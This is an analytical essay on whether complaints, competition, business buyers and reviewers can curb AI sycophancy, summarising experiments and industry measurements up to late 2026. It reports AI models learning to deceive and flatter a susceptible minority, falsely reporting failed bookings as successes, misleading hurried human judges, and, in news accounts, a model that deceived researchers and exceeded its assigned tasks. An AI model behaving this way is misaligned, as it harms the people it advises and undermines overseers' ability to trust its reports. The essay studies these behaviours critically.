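Support for the condition that users dislike the defect is weaker. Overt flattery lowers trust a little in some studies and not at all in others, while people who take sycophancy for fairness reward it. Whether average ratings fall depends on how many people notice. Let p be the share who do, d the number of points they deduct, and u the number of points that everyone else adds. Flattery lowers the average rating only if

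p · d > (1 − p) · u.

Suppose flattery raises quality ratings by 0.46 points among people who don't notice it, the gain in Cheng and colleagues' live chats, and 29% of people notice, the share among Bo and colleagues' students. Those who noticed would have to deduct more than 1.1 points on a seven-point scale to cancel the gain. If 80% noticed, a deduction of just over 0.1 points would be enough. The figures come from different tasks, so the example only illustrates how much the required deduction depends on the share who notice.

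A model whose flattery users notice can still win a test that measures something other than trust, as HH did in OpenAI's A/B test. If validation makes a conversation enjoyable, as Rathje and colleagues found, people may keep using an assistant whose judgment they trust slightly less.

The experiments show less about whether dissatisfied users complain or leave. Reddit users who recognise sycophancy sometimes do both, but in Cheng and colleagues' experiments sycophancy made people more inclined to return. No experiment with users can show whether a company will find the cause of the problem, because that depends on its engineers and managers.

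The results suggest that a company may not be able to tell from users' ratings whether its replacement model is still sycophantic. It could replace Naveed and Fain's most sycophantic assistant with their ordinary one, or the reverse, and see no difference in the ratings.

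## Whether complaints and competition can correct flattery that users do not see

Few users recognise subtle sycophancy, but the market could still correct it. A small minority of ChatGPT's users may have forced the April rollback, and a rival with a franker assistant could win customers without anyone complaining. But companies may instead learn from complaints to flatter people more discreetly.

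### Why complaints may favour subtle flattery

As long as users like agreement, a company that trains models on user approval and selects them by how often users return will make them more flattering. Complaints can reduce the flattery, but only once enough people notice it. Flattery should therefore rise until complaints harm the company, then fall slightly and stay at that level.

An invented example shows where the level of flattery might settle. Suppose the amount of flattery, f, ranges from 0 to 1, and a share f³ of users notice it. At f = 0.3 fewer than 3% notice, while at f = 0.9 about 73% do. The company raises f because users approve, but cuts it whenever more than 20% notice. Flattery then settles at f ≈ 0.58, where f³ = 0.2, so complaints remove the most blatant flattery but leave more than half the range untouched.

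A company could lower the resting level of flattery by acting when fewer users noticed it, but to halve that level it would have to act when one-eighth as many did. If the flattery became harder to notice, so that only f⁵ of users noticed it, the resting level would rise to 0.72.

Suppose the model flatters only 2% of users and is candid with everyone else. Even if it flatters them as much as it can and they all notice, only 2% of users have reason to complain, which is well below the company's 20% limit. That limit is unrealistically lax, since a far smaller share of users could have caused April's outcry. But targeting also allows more flattery under a strict limit. If the company acts as soon as 0.1% of users notice, the level of flattery settles at 0.1 when the model flatters everyone and at 0.37 when it flatters only 2% of users.

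The April events fit this pattern. HH went over the limit, and OpenAI returned to GG, which had stayed just under it. Goedecke warned at the time that the incentive to produce sycophantic models would remain even if OpenAI toned down GPT-4o.

Complaints can even increase flattery. Goedecke quotes Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, on the launch of an early memory feature. The team planned to let users read the profiles that the model had written of them, but hid the profiles because people were so offended by entries such as "Has narcissistic tendencies". Parakhin said this sensitivity was the reason for "extreme sycophancy RLHF". His tweet is one person's recollection, and OpenAI did not mention this in its post-mortem, but complaints from users who found GPT-5 cold had a similar effect.

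GPT-5 is also the best evidence against the complaints argument. OpenAI made it much less sycophantic than GPT-4o, although GG had provoked no general outcry, so something other than mass complaint can push flattery well below the level that users tolerate. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* suggests that flattery might also stop rising because models may already validate people about as much as they want. If so, flattery would not increase as it became better disguised, whereas the complaints argument predicts that it would. The argument would be seriously weakened if a company mocked for its model's gushing praise reduced one-sided advice by as much as it reduced the praise.

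### Training on simulated users

Five months before HH, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what a chatbot learns from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that behaved well in almost all of their test situations. Another language model played the users and rated the chatbot's answers. The researchers trained the chatbot on those ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process until the ratings stopped improving.

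The simulated users wanted support for a harmful habit, help with a booking, advice on whether to try something dangerous, or answers to political questions. The booking tool always failed, but users could not see the error. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot was encouraging drug use and theft, claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, leaving out the risks of dangerous choices and agreeing with extreme political views. Google's Gemma 2 models, which were up to three times as large, learned similar behaviour.

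In those runs, every simulated user rewarded bad answers. Williams and colleagues then repeated the conversations about harmful habits with a population in which as few as 2% of users would reward encouragement. The chatbot learned to identify those users from the background information it had about each user, and it encouraged their habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when nothing in the background described the susceptible users as gullible.

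Nobody had designed the chatbot to pick out susceptible people, but if a chatbot did so, critics would struggle to catch it. Nearly everyone who tried to reproduce an alarming screenshot would get a measured reply, as an editor at The Verge did in April, and many would conclude that the screenshot was fake.

The researchers also tried to prevent the harm by using GPT-4o-mini to filter out bad conversations before the chatbot was trained on them. This often helped. In the booking task, though, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and began talking users out of making them, for instance by asking whether they were sure about New York in this weather. Much like complaints in the invented example, the filter removed the behaviour it could detect, and the chatbot learned a less obvious way to avoid a thumbs-down.

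Adding standard safety data improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests but did little to stop it from encouraging harmful habits, even when that data made up 75% of the training data. Scores on the sycophancy tests that Sharma, Tong and colleagues had published in 2023 often did not change after training on user ratings, and when only 2% of users were susceptible, they were the same as the original model's.

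The simulated users only partly resemble ChatGPT's. They rated answers on demand, whereas real users rarely click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and their conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. The chatbot was also trained mainly on these ratings, while OpenAI combined thumbs data with several other rewards. Williams and colleagues wrote the susceptible users' preferences themselves and admit that one of their settings, the advice on dangerous choices, was unrealistic. They claim only that a small minority of real people plausibly rates answers this way.

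That much is easy to believe after the grateful emails Altman received in March 2025. ChatGPT's memory can also supply the kind of background information that the simulated chatbot used to learn whom to encourage. The experiment is good evidence that training on approval can teach a model to identify a susceptible minority when their ratings carry enough weight, but it can't show that OpenAI's training did so. OpenAI could check by sending the same messages to versions of the model from before and after the thumbs reward was added, once with memories of a dependent user and once with memories of a self-reliant one. If training had made the replies to the two users differ more, the model would have learned to target susceptible users.

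### Approval without better answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used real people as judges. They trained small models to answer questions about a long passage and to write programs. For each question, the model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. They trained one version of this model on a reward learned from Chatbot Arena votes and another on a reward learned from people's judgments of such arguments. They rewarded the programming model when its program passed the two simplest tests, because the human judges tended to check only a few simple cases.

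Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. They didn't know whether an output came from before or after training, and they earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
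|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. In the second row, the judges' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing at random between two answers.

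The judges used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the models were trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they were not putting in less effort. The trained models' mistakes were harder to find. Their arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and backed by more convincing invented evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read, contained fewer of the errors people usually look for, and could pass every test a judge wrote and still fail the full set.

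When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded a model for being correct, it became more accurate, and its remaining errors misled people far less often. The problem therefore came from rewarding answers that looked right to hurried evaluators.

This experiment concerned mistakes rather than flattery, and it did not include complaints. In some ways, ChatGPT's users are better placed than the judges to find errors, since they can take longer than three minutes and can sometimes try out an answer. But nobody pays them to find errors, and they may want the answer to be true. Still, the result supports an important step in the pessimistic argument, because training on approval reduced the errors that people could see but left the models wrong about as often as before.

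In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) later trained two newer small models to compete for simulated audiences with sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Twenty simulated people chose between two messages, and the researchers trained each model on the winners. The rate of misconduct rose in 18 of 20 comparisons across two models, two training methods and five kinds of misconduct, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful.

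The increases were sometimes small. With one training method, a Llama model beat its untrained version in about 56% of sales contests, while the share of its pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. (The paper's summary pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deception, but the figures come from different training methods.) Human participants who compared the pitches also chose the trained model's version 56% of the time. The same model's social media posts became more accurate with training, so competition for approval doesn't always reward deception. But El and Zou's audiences chose between messages without checking them against the facts, and most people judge a chatbot's advice the same way.

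### When competition could produce good advice

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) make the most developed case for competition in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*. They ask whether a user can get good advice from several companies when none of them shares her interests. The user and the companies each have a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome based on their preferences. Outcomes depend on the user's action a and the state of the world y, which she doesn't know.

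Their main assumption, market alignment, is that some weighted average of the companies' utilities nearly matches hers. There must be weights wᵢ, none negative and adding up to one, and a constant c such that

|Σᵢ wᵢUᵢ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every action and state. Here Uᵢ is company i's utility, u is the user's, and ε measures the mismatch.

Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who consults models made by rival drug companies. Each company wants patients to recover but also wants to sell its own drug. Suppose there are two companies, and each gains an extra 0.2 when the doctor prescribes its drug. Their average utility is then the doctor's utility plus 0.1, whichever drug she prescribes. Setting c to −0.1 makes the average match the doctor's utility exactly, so ε = 0.

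In the version of the theory closest to the chatbot market, the user tries all the models and keeps the one that serves her best. In any Nash equilibrium, where no company could do better by changing only its own model, her expected utility is at least U* − 2ε, where U* is what she would get from a model that fully shared her interests. The two drug companies would therefore serve the doctor about as well as an impartial adviser would.

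To prove this, suppose the user gets less than U* − 2ε. Any company could offer the ideal model, and she would switch to it. Since no company wants to, each must like the present outcome at least as much as the ideal one. The weighted average of their utilities must therefore be at least as high under the present outcome as under the ideal one. But that average is within ε of her own utility, so the present outcome can't be more than 2ε worse for her than the ideal.

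The drug companies' biases cancel because they point in different directions, but chatbot companies share an interest in pleasing users. No weighting removes a bias that every company has. Suppose each company gains 0.3 whenever a user goes ahead with the plan she brought, because people who are told they are right tend to come back. The best choice of c then leaves ε at 0.15, so the theorem would allow the café owner to end up 0.3 worse off than with an ideal adviser, on a scale from 0 to 1. She might do better than this minimum, as users usually did in the paper's small simulations.

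Collina and colleagues also consider companies that try to serve the user's interests but err at random. With enough such companies, the errors average out. By their formula, for ten possible actions and ten states of the world, about 415 independent models would bring ε down to 0.1 with 95% probability. Fewer might be enough, but only a handful of companies make leading chatbots, and their errors are hardly independent if they all train their models on human approval.

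The paper tests the assumption with 100 AI personas made by rewording a prompt. The best weighted combination of personas matched a set of ethical judgments with about half the error of the best single persona, and film ratings with about a quarter to a third of the error. This is encouraging where models differ by accident, but it is weak evidence about flattery, because rewording a prompt doesn't give the personas a shared commercial reason to please users.

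The theory also makes demanding assumptions about users. The woman with the café would have to know how well each chatbot's advice would serve her, on average, across all the questions she might ask, then question the best one skilfully and draw the right conclusions from its answers. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions are unrealistic and want future work to rely on them less. The students in Bo and colleagues' experiment rated a sycophantic chatbot as highly as one that helped them far more, so a trial period would not have led them to the better one.

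Whether users can judge the advice they get matters more than whether the companies' biases cancel. In the theory, companies want to be chosen only so that they can influence what the user does. A company that just wanted subscribers would have to give its best advice to a user who could judge it, even if every rival had the same bias. It would offer whatever felt best to a user who goes by how the conversation feels.

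The same difference explains an apparent conflict between two findings on personalised models. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to users with different interests. If companies can tailor a model to each user, competition protects all users under a fairly weak form of market alignment. If each company must offer everyone the same model, there can be equilibria in which users get no useful information. Yet tailoring allowed the chatbot in Williams and colleagues' experiment to exploit 2% of its users. In the theory, users abandon a model that advises them badly, whereas the simulated users in the experiment gave it a thumbs-up.

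More choice can leave users worse off even when they judge quality perfectly. *Market Games for Generative Models* (Wei, Shi and Zhang, 2026) gives an example with two equally large groups of users and two platforms that each choose one model to offer. At first the platforms choose different models, one scoring 0.90 with the first group and the other 0.80 with the second, for an average of 0.85. Then a new all-round model appears. Each platform does best by adopting it, so both do, and the average falls to 0.84. The loss is small and the numbers are invented, but a similar process could remove an assistant that suited a minority who wanted blunt advice.

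A long trial with real users could test whether competition corrects flattery. Researchers would give people two assistants, one already known to give better advice, and see which one people were using after several months. If most had moved to the better one, competition would work better than short experiments suggest. If they stayed with the worse one and were content, adding more companies would not help.

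### Whether a company can sell candour

A rival could advertise an assistant that tells people the truth, and some customers do choose by personality. Lambert writes that he switched to Claude in the summer of 2024 because of its personality, and that OpenAI's later improvements to ChatGPT's personality helped bring him back.

But a customer can tell whether an assistant sounds candid much more easily than whether it is candid. A brusque chatbot might tell the woman with the café to stop dithering because she obviously knows the trade, and still never ask about her savings. She could enjoy feeling that she had faced a tough critic, and the company would get the commercial benefit of candour without giving her any bad news.

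Independent test scores would make a company's claim that its assistant is candid more believable, as a safety rating supports a car maker's advertising. People would also have to want what the scores measured. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, most people offered a choice of response styles chose the sycophantic one. The case for selling candour would fail if customers who saw trustworthy scores still preferred the flattering assistant. It would be much stronger if a company published such scores, kept its assistant candid and lost no users.

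### Customers who can check the results

Businesses may be better able to demand accuracy. A firm that uses a model to write software or process insurance claims can count the bugs and the wrong payments. Over thousands of tasks, it can learn how good the model is even if its employees can't judge individual answers. It can also pay enough to influence what AI companies build. Wen and colleagues' result with the correctness reward suggests this pressure would help, because a model trained on real outcomes was more accurate and less misleading.

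The benefit may not reach people who want personal advice. A company can train a model to be strict about code but still indulge users who ask about their marriages, or sell one version to businesses and another to consumers. The business version is not always more candid. GPT-4o behaved worse through the API than in ChatGPT when Kirgis and colleagues compared them. Some businesses also want flattery. A shop may prefer a sales assistant that compliments customers on their taste, and a manager choosing a model may like one that tells him his strategy is sound.

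A better personality can make a model more useful for coding and research, but Lambert thinks it is extremely hard to separate those gains from whatever keeps users hooked. If business demand does protect consumers, sycophancy in personal advice should fall along with errors in paid work, and a widening gap between the two would be evidence against that claim.

### Reviewers who see many conversations

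A reviewer can detect flattery that no single user could. She can describe the same quarrel from each side, as Naveed and Fain did, or present the café once as her own plan and once as a stranger's. If she publishes the results, users can judge an assistant before relying on it, which makes its advice a little more like a search good.

In the invented example, if reviewers could reliably detect flattery above f = 0.2, and the company feared their reports as much as it fears an outcry, flattery would settle at 0.2 instead of 0.58, even if no user complained.

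Reviewers could also catch targeted flattery if they imitated the right users. Suppose a model flatters only one kind of user, who makes up 2% of users. A reviewer who tried ten realistic user profiles, picked at random, would have an 18% chance of including at least one such user, and an 87% chance with 100 profiles. The standard tests missed the targeting in Williams and colleagues' experiment because they did not include the cues that set it off. Real profiles are harder to imitate than this calculation implies, since the memories in them may have built up over months. Lambert thinks even OpenAI would find it almost impossible to cover the whole range of normal use.

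Publishing a test also lets companies train for it, the same risk OpenAI took when it used a sycophancy score to train GPT-5. Reviewers can limit this by keeping some questions secret and replacing them often. If companies' scores improved only on the published questions, reviewers too would be favoring models whose flattery is harder to detect. If scores also improved on the secret questions, public criticism would be correcting flattery that most users had never noticed.

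## How sycophantic assistants were by late 2026

If complaints about gushing praise also led companies to fix one-sided advice, later models should choose their arguments more evenly than earlier ones. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, by John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann of Carnegie Mellon University, offers the widest comparison. They listed 201 considerations that bear on 30 decisions, such as how much to save or how much of a prize to share with the loser, and recorded which ones a model raised when the user leaned one way or the other. An impartial adviser would raise the same considerations in both cases.

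Conlon and Schwardmann sent 60 opening messages, one for each leaning on each decision, to 54 models from eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Every model raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it. The first few models were moderately less one-sided than later ones. One-sidedness has risen slightly since 2024, but the rise is not statistically significant. Ratings of how much the models agreed with users and flattered them show no significant trend either.

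The two researchers take this as reassurance that companies are not making their models more sycophantic. It is less reassuring about market correction, because they ran the comparison about a year after the rollback. One-sidedness should have fallen by then if the public reaction had led the industry to present both sides of a question more fairly.

The researchers could have missed a modest improvement, though. They told every model to keep its replies to about two sentences, and in 24% of cases the grader found no considerations. They scored those replies as balanced, which makes the models look more alike than they are. An average across the industry can also hide progress at one company. The flattery ratings are especially weak evidence, because a model has little to praise when a person is deciding how many counting tasks to do for pay.

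### What one-sided advice did to people's choices

The same researchers tested whether this one-sidedness distorts decisions. In March 2026, 1,510 American adults each faced ten of the 30 decisions, many of them for real money. They first said which way they were leaning. The researchers then randomly assigned them to decide straight away, to chat for about three minutes with an ordinary chatbot, or to chat with one told to help them "feel confident in the way they're leaning". Both chatbots used GPT-4o in some conversations and GPT-5.2 in others.

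| | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Extra chance of raising a consideration if it favoured the user's leaning | 29 points | 59 points |
| Share of considerations on the user's side | 62% | 77% |
| Change in the gap between people with opposite leanings | −0.22 standard deviations | −0.03 (not significant) |

Without a chatbot, people with opposite leanings made choices that differed by about one standard deviation. Talking to the ordinary chatbot narrowed that gap by roughly a fifth, although most of its arguments supported what people already wanted to do. Of 249 researchers who made predictions about the result, 82% expected the gap to widen.

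Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that even a biased chatbot mentions things people have overlooked, and one new objection can outweigh several familiar arguments. The woman with the café might hear three reasons to go ahead and one warning about rent, but only the warning might be new to her. On questions with a correct answer, people who used the ordinary chatbot also made smaller errors.

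This is good evidence that ordinary sycophancy does less harm in many everyday decisions than its critics feared. But making the chatbot more sycophantic removed about 85% of its moderating effect. The researchers did not test a chatbot less sycophantic than the ordinary one, which might have helped people more.

Of the parts of sycophancy compared, the share of supporting arguments best predicted the effect on people's choices, and flattery predicted it worst. So the part that users can most easily see seems to matter least to their decisions. Awareness didn't help much either, since the ordinary chatbot affected people who named flattery as a drawback of AI about as much as it affected everyone else. The more sycophantic chatbot made people more certain of their choices than the ordinary one did, but apparently reduced their errors by less.

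Conlon and Schwardmann conclude that neither supply nor demand is likely to make AI advice more distorting. On the supply side, their ordinary chatbot was already more sycophantic than 65% of the 54 models, and at the recent pace models would take about ten years to match the more sycophantic version. On the demand side, participants slightly preferred the ordinary chatbot to that version, and preferred GPT-5.2 to GPT-4o by a wider margin. They asked for AI help mainly with decisions where they later found it useful, and the ordinary chatbot moderated the choices of weekly AI users more than those of other people.

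This is a reasonable argument that sycophancy won't rise steadily, but not that it will fall, because companies may already supply about as much agreement as users like. Few of the decisions involved anyone's pride, and Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may do more damage where a person's identity or ego is at stake.

### Advice about people's own lives

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations with Claude from March and April 2026 and found about 38,000 in which someone asked what to do in their own life. A Claude model graded whether Claude was willing to disagree, held its position when challenged, gave praise in proportion to merit and spoke frankly.

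The grader found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationship conversations were 12% of the total, so they accounted for about a third of the sycophantic ones. In them, Claude sometimes agreed that a partner was in the wrong after hearing only one side, or helped users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness. A user who wants that answer could easily mistake it for insight, so much of the sycophancy the grader caught was probably subtle.

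Users' objections made Claude more sycophantic. Users challenged it in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% on other subjects. Across all subjects, Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. These customers were using what Hirschman called voice to complain about candour.

Anthropic used the patterns it found to write artificial conversations about relationships and trained its next models on them. A separate copy of Claude graded the models' answers against the company's published account of how Claude should behave. Opus 4.7 was then half as sycophantic as Opus 4.6 in relationship advice, and less sycophantic on other subjects too. When one person asked whether their texts were clingy, an earlier model changed its answer under pressure. Opus 4.7 said the texts were not clingy, but pointed out that the person had described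 anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

This is the clearest published example of a company reducing subtle sycophancy. Judging by Anthropic's account, no public outcry about Claude's relationship advice prompted it. Staff looked for the problem themselves, which fits the view that corrections depend on their judgement. Anthropic also has a reputation for caution to protect, so commercial motives may have played a part.

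The size of the improvement is less certain. Anthropic measured it by having the new models continue conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. This is a hard test, but if Opus 4.6 had produced some of those failures, the choice of conversations favoured its successor. Many other things changed between the two models, and Anthropic says it cannot tell how much the new training contributed. The 9% figure also cannot be compared with the scores OpenAI published when it launched GPT-5, because the two companies used different conversations and graders.

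### ChatGPT in the app and through the API

Kirgis and colleagues simulated conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-5 and scored overt praise separately from support for delusions. GPT-5 scored lower than GPT-4o on both. But GPT-5 in the ChatGPT app still averaged nearly one instance of sycophancy per reply, and it praised the user more often than it pushed back. Despite public criticism, overt flattery persisted in these conversations as of October 2025.

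GPT-5 suggested seeking outside help more often as the conversation went on, which was one improvement over GPT-4o, whose suggestions peaked at its fourth reply and then declined. But the team used temporary chats without stored memories and stopped after 20 turns. People whose delusions grow over weeks of conversation, with memory switched on, may get worse replies than the team saw.

GPT-4o behaved worse through the API than in the ChatGPT app, where it suggested outside help 40 times as often. GPT-5 behaved somewhat better through the API than in the app. Comparing the two models only through the API would therefore overstate how much ChatGPT's users gained from the change to GPT-5. The comparison of 54 models also used the API, so its results may not match what people see in each company's app.

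The date of testing mattered as much as the connection. Tests of GPT-5 through the API in mid-August 2025 found about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour. By early October the ratio had roughly reversed. OpenAI had updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October, after working with more than 170 mental health experts. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, this work reduced poor responses in sensitive conversations by 65–80%. The update may explain the reversal, although Kirgis and colleagues could not see what had changed behind the API. If it does, OpenAI was able to change this behaviour within weeks once it tried.

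The available measures capture different kinds of sycophancy. The division below is approximate.

| Measure | Kind of sycophancy | Change over time |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided choice of considerations, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* | Subtle | No significant trend since 2024 |
| Rated flattery, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* | Overt | No significant trend |
| Praise in the ChatGPT app, Kirgis and colleagues | Overt | Lower in GPT-5 than in GPT-4o |
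| Support for delusions in the ChatGPT app, Kirgis and colleagues | Mostly subtle to the person concerned | Lower in GPT-5 than in GPT-4o |
| Sycophancy in relationship advice, Anthropic | Both, but often subtle | Halved from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 |
| Sycophancy score at GPT-5's launch, OpenAI | Unclear | Much lower in GPT-5 than in GPT-4o |

The improvements came from companies that had trained their models against sycophancy, and they included reductions in some of its subtle forms. This is some evidence against the claim that companies can fix only crude flattery. The comparison across the industry shows no similar progress, so it gives little support to the idea that competition spreads the fix from one company to the next.

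Users' continuing complaints about flattery add little to these measurements, because people can complain only about what they notice, and they may get better at noticing flattery while the models improve. An absence of complaints would be equally hard to interpret, since the flattery might have gone or become more convincing.

### What OpenAI now checks before a release

In May 2025 OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release checks, and it published results from such tests with GPT-5 that August. It has since given the subject less prominence. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), its safety report on the models it released in July, has no section named after sycophancy. The alignment chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, has none either. It covers disobeying restrictions, deceiving users and behaving differently under evaluation. OpenAI may still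 test for sycophancy under a broader heading, such as misaligned behaviour in ChatGPT conversations. But without a regular, separately named score, outsiders can't easily track sycophancy from one model to the next.

OpenAI has adopted a method that could have helped in April 2025. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three models, it took past conversations from ChatGPT users who allow this and had the new model rewrite the last reply in each. It graded the new replies automatically and used the results to forecast that unacceptable replies about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%, and that prohibited sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07%. The method can detect changes too small for an ordinary A/B test, without exposing users to the new model's mistakes.

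The same method could measure sycophancy by replaying thousands of requests for advice like the café owner's. It would still miss some of the worst cases, because the new model writes only the final reply. A model that slowly draws someone into a delusion does so over many replies, each of which affects what the person writes next.

OpenAI's record on its other promises is mixed, but better than nothing:

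- It said it would pay more attention to personal advice. The October 2025 update came with new tests for emotional reliance, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) includes mental health tests with simulated users.
- It said it would explain even subtle updates. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page now lists separate reports for minor releases, such as a change to GPT-6 Luna on 29 October 2026.
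- It said it would give its testers' impressions more weight. Outsiders can't check this, because the decisions happen inside the company.

OpenAI has also tried to build a persona that should "feel no obligation to be subservient", according to TechRadar's *View your relationship to the user as one of equals*. That might make the assistant less fawning, but it would not necessarily make it ask how long the café owner's savings would last. A blunt tone could also make one-sided advice more convincing.

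### The cancelled launch of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's most important promise was that bad behaviour could stop a launch. In September 2026 it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company expected the model to be much better at working without human help. In internal tests, however, the model disregarded instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks.

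Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* that OpenAI's Saachi Jain said GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One tested whether the model stayed within what its users had authorised, and the other tested whether it reported what it had done.

The cancellation shows that OpenAI will give up a valuable release because of how a model behaves. In May 2025 the company had named deception as one of the grounds for blocking a launch, so in this case it kept its word. The cancellation is much weaker evidence about sycophancy. In April 2025, OpenAI had good test scores, contented users and a few uneasy testers. In September 2026 it had poor scores on two safety evaluations, which are far easier to defend as a reason to block a launch than testers' unease.

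The commercial incentives also differ between the two cases. A business that gives an AI agent access to its email and accounts will be angry if the agent exceeds its permissions or lies about what it did, so OpenAI had both commercial and safety reasons to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. A model that flatters people about their marriages may please the customers it harms, so OpenAI would have to correct it despite its users' ratings.

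A worse score does not always stop a release, even when it measures how often agents exceed their instructions. OpenAI acknowledged in July that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions users had not asked for, but released it because the rates were still low. That may have been sensible, but without a published threshold, outsiders can't predict how much worse a model would have to be, on this or on sycophancy, before OpenAI held it back.

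The two faults can overlap. An agent that falsely reports success tells its user something pleasant and untrue, as the chatbot in Williams and colleagues' experiment did when bookings failed. But the news reports do not establish that GPT-6.1 Astra misreported its actions to please anyone. It might have been hiding that it had broken a rule, or it might have been trained to finish tasks by any means.

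A closer test of the promise would be whether OpenAI held back a model that users preferred in A/B tests and that did well on everything except sycophancy. That would be the opposite of what it decided in April 2025. No such case is publicly known. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), its report on the next version, on 17 November, seven weeks after news of the cancellation.

### Models that stop listening to good reasons

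A company can also suppress sycophancy too much. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons a model might change its answer. In unsupported yielding, which should be rare in a good assistant, the model abandons a correct answer because the user objects without offering evidence. In rational updating, which should be common, it corrects a wrong answer after receiving relevant evidence.

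The researchers tested four small open models on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, fact-checking and mathematics. Before any extra training, the models gave up correct answers in 17% to 74% of cases on average when users pushed back without evidence. They corrected wrong answers in 54% to 64% of cases when shown a reference note, but in 40% to 56% when the same note appeared as the user's own opinion. The models therefore already gave users' evidence less credit than they should have.

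Ma and colleagues then trained each model on pairs of better and worse answers to teach it to withstand pressure. This reduced yielding in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. In nine of those 12, the model also became less willing to update, by at least one of the two measures. The worst result came from a Llama model on fact-checking questions. Its rate of yielding fell by 33 points, but its rate of accepting good evidence fell by about 50 points.

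Training for both goals at once worked better, but it still failed to improve both in seven of the 16 combinations. The researchers found that many of the same components inside the models were involved in both kinds of change, which may be why reducing one so often damaged the other. The same Llama model avoided the trade-off on questions about little-known people and things, where it yielded less and updated more. Larger commercial assistants may separate the two more easily than these small models did.

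The result matters for how companies measure progress, because a stubborn model would do well on a test that only counts how often it gives in, even though users might find it harder to correct when it was wrong. Anthropic's grader credits Claude for holding its position when challenged, so some of the improvement in Opus 4.7 could in principle be stubbornness, but the model's answer about the anxious texts suggests that stubbornness doesn't explain all of it.

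A better test would challenge the assistant twice. If the woman with the café says only that she is sure about her plan, the assistant should keep asking about her savings. If she replies that she has enough to live on for two years, it should change its advice.
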